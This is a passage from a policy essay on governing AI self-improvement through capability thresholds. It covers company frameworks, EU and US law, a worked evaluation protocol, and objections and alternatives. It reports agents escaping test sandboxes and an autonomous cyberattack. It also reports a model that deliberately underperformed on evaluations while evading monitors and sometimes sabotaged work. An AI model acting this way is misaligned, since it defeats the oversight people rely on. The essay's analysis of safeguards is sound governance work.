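| Step | What prompted it | Did it follow from one of the three signs? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The prospect of automated AI development | Yes, in anticipation |
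| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack, and Astra's hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's escape from its sandbox | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | A decision to require better security and alignment | Not on Amodei's account |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, and the proposed 60 to 90 days | The danger of full recursive self-improvement | Yes, in anticipation |

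No company has publicly stopped work because its agents' messages became unreadable or because its model proved a theorem. The incidents led to halts, but worry about self-improvement has so far led only to a short wait and proposals for longer ones. This may be because an escape is a definite event that embarrasses the company, while self-improvement shows up as a gradual rise on a chart, which most people there welcome.

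### Safeguards that have to be ready beforehand

The most detailed proposal for responding to automated AI research is *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. It recommends four safeguards and ties them to two thresholds.

By the time AI agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, the company should:

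- thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems and why it thinks they are safe, without relying on AI to assess the evidence unless it has a compelling reason to trust that AI
- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for instance by starting a training run nobody authorised

By the time agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities, the company should also:

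- quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally
- have security strong enough to stop thieves, insiders and the AI systems themselves from taking its critical software

A company has crossed the first of these thresholds if losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic had probably crossed it by October 2026. Its staff informally estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive. If so, they would lose more than 90% of their output without the agents. Even if AI only doubled the pace of progress, as METR found, losing it would halve that pace. Laying off half the staff would probably do less damage, because the company would still have its chips and agents.

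The other threshold is much higher. Agents would have to be able to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues thought AI might never cross this threshold, because rapid improvement through software alone might not happen.

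They called their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", because most of the safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If Anthropic crossed the lower threshold in October 2026, it should have started preparing by October 2024, before the recommendations existed. Anyone who wants strong security to follow a crossing therefore needs a separate, earlier trigger for starting to build it.

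Company frameworks mostly attach security measures to their AI-research thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level required stronger security. At "Critical", OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends levels of protection against theft of a model's weights, and in 2025 it extended its safety reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that are good at AI research. Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its announcement in November that it had met its threshold did not trigger an automatic halt.

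OpenAI has since moved towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

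A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof by making work wait until someone shows that it is safe, whereas a tripwire lets work continue until someone shows that a line has been crossed. The two fit together well, since crossing a tripwire could trigger the requirement for a safety case. For example, an AI company would need a safety case only once its AI had started choosing most of the company's experiments.

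The weakness of safety cases is that people have to judge them. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that contested judgement calls about whether to block a model are unavoidable given the state of the science. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap leaves less to argue about because an inspector can count chips. But it slows careful companies as much as reckless ones, and it would have to exempt safety research, which brings back some of the judgement calls.

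### What the law can do

The European Commission has some of the strongest legal powers over advanced AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists models "training other models" among its concerns, which comes close to self-improvement. But none of the three signs triggers a duty by itself. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter treatment, once its training uses more than 10^25 calculations.

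It is less certain that the Act applies to models used only inside companies. A model may help build its own successor long before it goes on sale, and it may never be sold. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover testing at this stage because of an exemption for research. The Commission may soon test this argument. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had broken out of test environments.

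In the United States, states have legislated before the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This would cover some uses of a secret language, but not a language that is merely hard to read. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports.

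These laws mostly provide for notification, the mildest response. California's fines reach $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model by a week. Amodei argues that a federal law should let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as wanting any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and as opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

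The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the accord commits them to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the deal more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

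At the other extreme is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Like Schmidt's signs, these traits are developments on the way to something worse, but the bill makes each one a red line instead of a tripwire.

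That difference makes the wording matter far more. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Schmidt's signs would have the same problem if they became prohibitions. A ban on original mathematics would outlaw public models that can solve open problems, and a ban on agents inventing their own language could apply to a team of agents that had developed some slang. Self-improvement is the best candidate for a prohibition, if the law defines it as AI building better AI without people understanding and approving each step. Casar seems to have reached a similar view, since he called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

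### Rivals, and how much time a delay buys

A company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over Chinese models.

The gain in safety may be much smaller. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts in January, it will have better methods and can make up much of the lost time. If so, the commercial cost should also be mostly temporary. The delay gives the rest of the world hardly any extra time, but it is still useful if the company spends those weeks improving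 its security.

Waiting periods work better because they interrupt the feedback between one model and the next. Lifland estimated how far each would push back two milestones.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

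The first milestone is delayed by roughly the length of the wait, which makes sense because researchers always work with a model that much older than their newest one. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid ever waiting by making many small improvements, none of them significant on its own.

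Two months of delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the American lead over China. Whether that delay is enough depends on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. Amodei thinks the risks can become very small with the right choices. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than any American lead could cover. He therefore wants to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would want US companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

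Companies have looked for agreement among themselves. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). A month earlier, Altman had written that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

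OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. It wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That check would cover the concern behind Schmidt's private-language sign, but the proposal leaves open where the threshold lies and how a company would pass. A legibility test with an agreed pass mark could partly fill that gap.

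The US and Chinese governments have agreed on less. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. According to Condon, Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". After the two met again in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Either government could use the hotline to report that somebody had crossed a tripwire, but neither has promised to act on such a report.

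Schmidt has also helped to write a plan for the case where governments can't agree. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence, somewhat as nuclear powers deter each other from attacking. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It works like this:

1. A state sees that a rival is close to overwhelming power through AI, most likely by having AI do AI research at great speed.
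2. It can't accept either outcome, since the rival may end up dominating it or may lose control of the AI.
3. It sabotages the project, starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and going as far as physical strikes on data centres if those fail.
4. Because every state expects this, none tries to race ahead.

To make the arrangement more stable, they recommended that states build data centres away from cities, accept inspections and spell out how they would escalate.

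In effect, this is a tripwire on self-improvement in which a hostile state watches, decides and responds. It solves the problem of a company that won't stop itself. But the state can see buildings and power lines much more easily than it can see who chooses the experiments inside, so it has to guess when the tripwire has been crossed, and a false alarm could start a war. It would also do little against a group that improved its AI mainly through better software on chips it already had, because the state might see nothing new until very late.

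Its defenders can reply that nobody has to carry out the threat for it to work, and that fear of a mistaken attack gives both sides a reason to allow inspections. The threat is valuable if it leads to inspections, but otherwise it leaves each government with a very dangerous response and poor information about when to use it.

### A worked protocol for self-improvement

The following protocol is for a single company. It requires scrutiny when AI chooses most of the experiments, and blocks the next large training run if the people approving that run can't explain it. The thresholds and results are invented.

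To take the reading, a resident evaluator, whom the company can't dismiss without the government's consent, randomly selects 200 experiments from the past month. Each experiment's chance of selection is proportional to the number of chips it used, so the sample reflects where the computing power went. The evaluator counts an experiment as the AI's choice if the AI proposed it and no person seriously considered an alternative.

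The AI chose 116 of the 200, or 58%, with a margin of error of about seven points, so the true share is probably between 51% and 65%. The tripwire goes off whenever the evaluator cannot rule out a share above 50%, so a reading of 44% would have triggered it. Such an early trigger is reasonable because the immediate response takes little effort.

**The first three days.** The evaluator sends the reading to the company's head of safety and to a government agency at the same time, so that nobody can hold it back. The company has three days to challenge the count, but it may not challenge the threshold itself. A second evaluator then reclassifies 50 of the experiments without seeing the original classifications.

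If the count is confirmed, the newest model may still write code and run experiments that people have chosen, but it must not choose experiments or training data for the next large model.

The **explanation test** takes place by day 14. The evaluator picks 20 planned changes to the next model, including every change that affects monitoring, honesty or the model's goals. The managers who will approve the run are interviewed separately, without AI help. For each change, someone has to explain what it does, why the company wants it and why it is safe, with some evidence that doesn't come from the AI under review. The evaluator names the changes only on the day of the interviews, so that rehearsed answers are less useful.

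To pass, the managers must explain at least 16 of the 20 changes, including every change that affects safety. They explain 17. Two of the other three only make training faster. The third changes how the model earns rewards for reporting its own mistakes, and the only evidence that it is safe is a summary written by the current model. The company fails because its managers can't explain a change that affects safety.

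**The decision, by day 21.** A committee of the board decides, and its members' pay doesn't depend on when the next model comes out. The protocol limits its options:

| Result of the explanation test | What the committee may do |
|---|---|
| At least 16 explained, including every safety change | Start the run |
| At least 16 explained, but not every safety change | Remove or independently test the unexplained changes, then repeat the interviews |
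| Fewer than 16 explained | Wait at least 60 days, then repeat the whole test |
| No decision by the deadline | Nothing, because the run may not start |

The committee removes the change to the reward. The evaluator repeats the interviews with a new selection of changes, the managers pass, and the run starts on day 35, two weeks later than planned. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the time horizon of the best public models grows by about 9% in two weeks. That delay is small compared with the benefit of finding a change to the model's honesty training that nobody at the company could explain.

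The limit on the newest model stays in place until two monthly readings in a row fall below 44%, or until managers pass the explanation test for two large runs in a row. The government agency gets the evaluator's record of every reading, interview and decision. If the company starts the run without passing, the agency should be able to order it to stop, a power US regulators don't yet have.

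## Where governing by threshold fails, and the replies

A protocol like this one works only if the company keeps its thresholds when a reading gets close to them, and companies' records on this are mixed. The risk that a company will change its thresholds is one of several objections to governing AI by threshold. Some apply to any tripwire, while others count much more against one of Schmidt's three signs than against the other two.

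### Lines that move

A company usually writes a threshold long before any model approaches it, when vague wording does no harm and a strict promise is easy to make. Once a model comes close, people can dispute what the vague wording means, the promise becomes hard to keep, and the company finds reasons to rewrite both. Anthropic and OpenAI have had frameworks since late 2023, which is long enough to check whether this happens.

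| When | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turns its threshold for AI that can survive and copy itself into a prompt for more testing, and adds a threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits the AI-research threshold into two levels | More precise |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to weaken safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | Looser |
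| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the security standard that it adopts the same month | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause, along with the lower of its two AI-research levels | Looser |
| April and July 2026 | Anthropic rewords the remaining AI-research threshold | Mixed |
| August 2026 | OpenAI starts rewriting its framework as Astra nears the Critical level | Unsettled |

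Anthropic has therefore changed its AI-research threshold four times, and admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, so that people alone would make half as much progress this year as last, but AI doubles what they achieve. Progress continues at last year's pace, though half of it now depends on AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because nothing suggests that progress is about to accelerate. The decision is defensible, but Anthropic made it only four months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

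The May 2025 change had the worst timing. Just as Anthropic was switching on its stronger safeguards for the first time, it decided that their security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It reasoned that the main danger at that level came from many people misusing an unguarded model, and that those people were more likely to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards than to steal it. This may well be right, but the argument would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

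The promise to pause was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace an escape clause back to the first version, where it covered only an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This situation may be rare, because the leading US companies are usually within a few months of each other. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

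In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level. But on 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model Astra had Critical hacking ability. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

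Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and continued the rest. This complied with the rule only if the new controls counted as the required safeguards, and OpenAI was the only judge of that.

But some of these revisions were improvements. Anthropic demoted its self-copying threshold because it no longer thought that ability needed stronger safeguards at the level it had first chosen. Keeping the threshold would have meant spending money on the wrong protection. OpenAI's 2025 revision also changed less than headlines suggested. As Fortune (2025) reported, the company had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". But it scored that risk after applying safeguards, so a capable, well-guarded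 model could have passed under either version. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's February rewrite at first but warmed to it, partly because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

Drafters of tripwires in a young field shouldn't expect to forbid revisions, but they can control when a looser rule takes effect. If it applied only to models whose training starts at least six months after the change, a company could still correct its mistakes but couldn't exempt a model that was about to cross the threshold. With that delay, Anthropic's exclusion of insiders would not have covered the first models to need the safeguards. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, which makes the loosening of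 a rule public but doesn't delay it.

### No day of crossing

Schmidt predicted that there would be no single day when everyone realised what AI had become, and Anthropic's experience supports his prediction. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. This uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

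A threshold can be useful even when change is gradual. The 0.08% blood alcohol limit for driving is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody becomes dangerous at exactly that level. It works because a breath test is quick and the police don't have to show that a particular driver was about to crash. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether AI has a comparable test, which varies by capability.

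In hacking, a demonstration can leave little doubt that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to declaring that Astra had reached it. Experts had given the model a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model combined the browser flaws into an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. In biology, Anthropic was still uncertain after more than nine months because nobody can run the decisive experiment.

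Self-improvement falls in between. A threshold on acceleration will stay vague, but an evaluator can measure the share of experiments that AI chooses. A threshold on that share still won't mark a natural boundary, but people will at least know whether they have crossed it.

### Models already in use

Developers have traditionally done their most thorough safety tests shortly before releasing a model. By then, their own staff may have been using it for months. An AI that helps to build its successor does so before release, so a self-improvement tripwire tied to release would be almost useless.

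The Hugging Face attack was worse than this objection implies, because the evaluation itself was the dangerous event. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to assess agents used only internally if they were a substantial advance. But OpenAI later acknowledged that before the attack it had not been monitoring every training and test run in which models used tools.

Companies can apply their checks earlier, while models are still internal, and they have begun to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that models like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover internal models that could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. When Williams and Freund reviewed that policy, they knew of no other leading company that did this in a structured way.

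Testing finished models leaves a gap during training, when models now use tools. The best available substitute is to run smaller-scale training first and check the results, as OpenAI did in August before it restarted its largest run. But a smaller run is informative only if behaviour doesn't change much with scale, and the possibility that it does is part of the reason for having tripwires.

### Companies that judge themselves

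Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Everyone in this chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that does the assessing. The company denies disbanding it.

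In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But in July the company narrowed the group of employees who must receive the complete reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Williams and Freund, writing before either change, thought the company would still be "grading its own homework".

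Companies that judge themselves have still announced crossing their own thresholds. OpenAI declared Astra Critical, and Anthropic told its investors that it had met its AI-research threshold, though neither had to disclose this. But OpenAI released Astra two days after the declaration, and Anthropic made its announcement more than eight months after dropping its promise to pause. Karnofsky had argued that a company would judge itself more honestly if the result had milder consequences for it, and these cases fit his argument. They fit equally well with a less flattering explanation, that companies admit to crossing a threshold once crossing it no longer requires them to stop.

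The obvious answer is to use an outside evaluator, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that this is practical. The arrangement was limited, though, because Anthropic decided which parts of the evidence the public could see. Having the evaluator also report to a government agency, as in the protocol, would solve most of that problem without publishing trade secrets.

### Tests that stop measuring

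When a score decides whether a project continues, people start working to raise the score, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it does in ordinary use. Benchmarks can also fail by accident. Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser engine that had become public more recently. Astra did well again, and used two previously unknown flaws.

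Fresh, private tasks fixed the problem in this case, but each generation of models needs a new test. They work less well for AI research, where a good new task may take specialists weeks to complete. Combining measures helps if they are hard to game by the same method. A company could inflate its model's measured time horizon by training on similar tasks, but that wouldn't help its managers explain to an evaluator why the next model is safe.

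### Capability and risk

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against equating capability with danger. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity, which transformed society over decades because factories, laws and habits took that long to change. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the much slower adoption of those products. They argue that most of the benefit and harm comes from use, so measuring what a model can do in a laboratory reveals little about either.

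Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, since the text may be identical, but an email filter can check who sent it and to how many people. They would therefore put most defences outside the model. They also think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes society fragile, because nobody else prepares for the restriction to fail.

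Much of what happened in 2026 supports them. OpenAI's model made progress on hundreds of open mathematical problems in October, and Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications. Astra reached Critical, the level OpenAI had reserved for qualitatively new threats, and went on general release that week, with its most advanced hacking functions limited at first to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were other layers of protection behind these refusals. Astra's hacking skill also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. On this evidence, a rule that banned Critical models could have made software less secure.

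But how well safeguards work depends partly on the model's capabilities. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. Astra still broke fewer restrictions overall than its predecessor, and OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. But anyone who relies on monitoring to make a capability safe has to keep measuring that capability, in case it starts to defeat the monitoring.

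Slow adoption also doesn't describe AI laboratories well. A hospital must buy a new model, test it and retrain its staff before using it, whereas the company that built the model can put a million copies to work on its own research as soon as its security rules allow. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has slow parts too, such as large experiments. That is a reasonable doubt about how far an intelligence explosion would go, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such limits are not close.

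Their argument therefore weakens the mathematics tripwire most, since a proof has to go through many people before it can hurt anyone. It leaves the self-improvement tripwire mostly intact. The tripwire on private languages even fits their view, because it protects one of the defences outside the model. Crossing any of the three should prompt questions about access and safeguards, and whether work stops should depend on the answers.

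### Dangers that are not on the list

A company's staff learn from a short list what to work on and, by implication, what to leave alone. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy removed the references to cyber operations, Williams and Freund noticed. The policy had assessed hacking as an ability but never made it a formal category, and they guessed that Anthropic no longer expected it to cause a catastrophe. By August, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, Axios reported.

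OpenAI's list had a different gap, because its 2025 revision set no threshold for the ability to undermine safeguards. It put that ability in a secondary group of "research categories" to study. The main story of the following summer was agents getting round their restrictions. At least one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was at the High level for hacking, while Astra, the first model above the Critical line, was not involved. The revision also removed persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Karnofsky had put mass persuasion among his six candidates four months earlier.

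Karnofsky had good reasons for keeping the list short, however. Someone has to build a test and prepare safeguards for each tripwire, so a company with 24 of them would probably test most of them badly. He also left out some dangers because another tripwire, such as the one on AI research, would give early warning of them.

A way to act on dangers that aren't on the list would help more than a longer list. The resident evaluator could be allowed to start the mildest responses, such as notifying the government, over anything that looks dangerous. Once a year, someone outside the company could also check which of the industry's worst incidents the company's tripwires would have caught. A reviewer looking back on 2026 would want to know why the known harm came from below the Critical line.

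### Alarms that wear out

After repeated false alarms, people learn to ignore real ones, and in at least one field this has led to deaths. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that raising an area's share of false alarms by one standard deviation increased deaths by 12% to 29%. AI had an early false alarm that sceptics still bring up. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

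The comparison with tornadoes is only partly fair, because thousands of people are supposed to take shelter after a tornado warning, whereas the first response to a tripwire might involve one evaluator and a few officials, whose job is to check alarms that usually turn out to be false. Fatigue becomes a serious problem when weak signs trigger costly or public responses, such as a halt to training.

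Reporting how each alarm turned out also helps. OpenAI's August warning about Astra was a suspicion, which the company then confirmed in public. If companies published the outcome every time, including when the suspicion proved wrong, people could judge the next alarm by the record of past ones instead of mostly by what they already think of the company, as they do now.

### The alternatives

People who distrust capability thresholds have proposed several other ways to govern AI. Each avoids some of these objections, though two of them depend on another kind of threshold.

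| Approach | Objections it mostly escapes | Objections it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies | No day of crossing; models already in use | Companies judging themselves; a line that may need redrawing |
| Incident triggers | No day of crossing; capability is not risk | Companies judging themselves, if they decide what to report |
| Computing thresholds | Vague wording; no day of crossing; late testing | Capability is not risk; the measure becomes a target; the line soon needs redrawing |
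| Liability | Lines that move; dangers missing from the list | None in full, but it acts only after harm |
| Resilience | Nearly all of them | Dangers missing from the list, since people can't prepare for what they haven't imagined |

**Rules for companies.** Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate the companies that develop the most advanced AI, not particular models. The rules could apply to a company once it spends enough on AI research. They would cover internal use, security and staff with access to secrets, which aren't tied to any single model. This approach also fits Drexler's picture of research spread over many services, where no one model improves itself.

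California's SB 53 is a hybrid, with its strictest duties falling on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is intended to meet both California's requirements and the EU's. A regulator can use spending to decide who has to run tests, but will still need a tripwire to decide what happens after a bad result, including when to stop. A spending threshold also misses a small group that does something dangerous with a model it downloaded.

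**Incident triggers.** An incident is a definite event and involves real behaviour, not a guess about what a model could do. Both of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 followed incidents. But the company often learns of an incident first and has reasons to keep quiet. The researchers who found the German wiki posts suspected that this was true of OpenAI. A basic design choice, according to Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), is how close an event must come to actual harm before somebody has to report it. Aviation sets that threshold low. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own near misses confidentially, with some protection from penalties.

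The strongest argument for this approach is that near misses give warning before a disaster. The approach is much weaker against dangers that give no warning. For example, a laboratory could hand over the direction of its research to AI over several months without anything an employee would recognise as an incident.

**Computing thresholds.** A developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so a threshold based on computing is definite, easy to check and can be applied early. But it goes out of date quickly. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Lermen reports, then two years after a government sets a threshold of 10^25 calculations, a model trained with an eighth of that amount can perform as well as one trained at the threshold when it was set, and the rules won't cover it.

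The number of models above the threshold is also growing. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. By their estimate, a relative threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would capture a steadier 14 to 16 a year. Toby Ord described another gap in compute thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025): companies can also make AI more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a limit on training doesn't count. Compute is still a good way to decide which models to examine first.

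**Liability.** If companies have to pay for the damage they cause, nobody needs to foresee the particular danger or agree on a threshold. Schmidt told Gardels that Western companies worry a great deal about liability, and he expected well-run companies to behave responsibly if people could sue them.

Liability has a weakness, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Take a company worth $200 billion with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $2 billion. It has reason to spend only a fifth as much on prevention as it should. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts would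 add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Compulsory insurance could help too. Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argued in *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025) that insurers would insist on standards and audits to limit their own losses. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for a runaway research programme.

**Resilience.** Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society better at absorbing shocks, whatever AI turns out to do. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, addressed the timing in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). When a dangerous ability first appears, only a few companies have it, but it later becomes cheap and available to almost anyone. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and would use it to build defences instead of trying to stop the spread indefinitely. OpenAI's plan for Astra uses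 such a buffer on a small scale, by widening access for people who defend computer systems while restricting Astra's most advanced hacking functions for everyone else.

Resilience depends least on companies' honesty, and it is useful even if every forecast about AI is wrong. It does little about a company that loses control of its own research, because the danger starts inside the company, where society's defences don't reach. It is also slow. Work on replacing encryption has to start well before anyone can use a codebreaking AI, so society needs a tripwire to detect the first signs of one.
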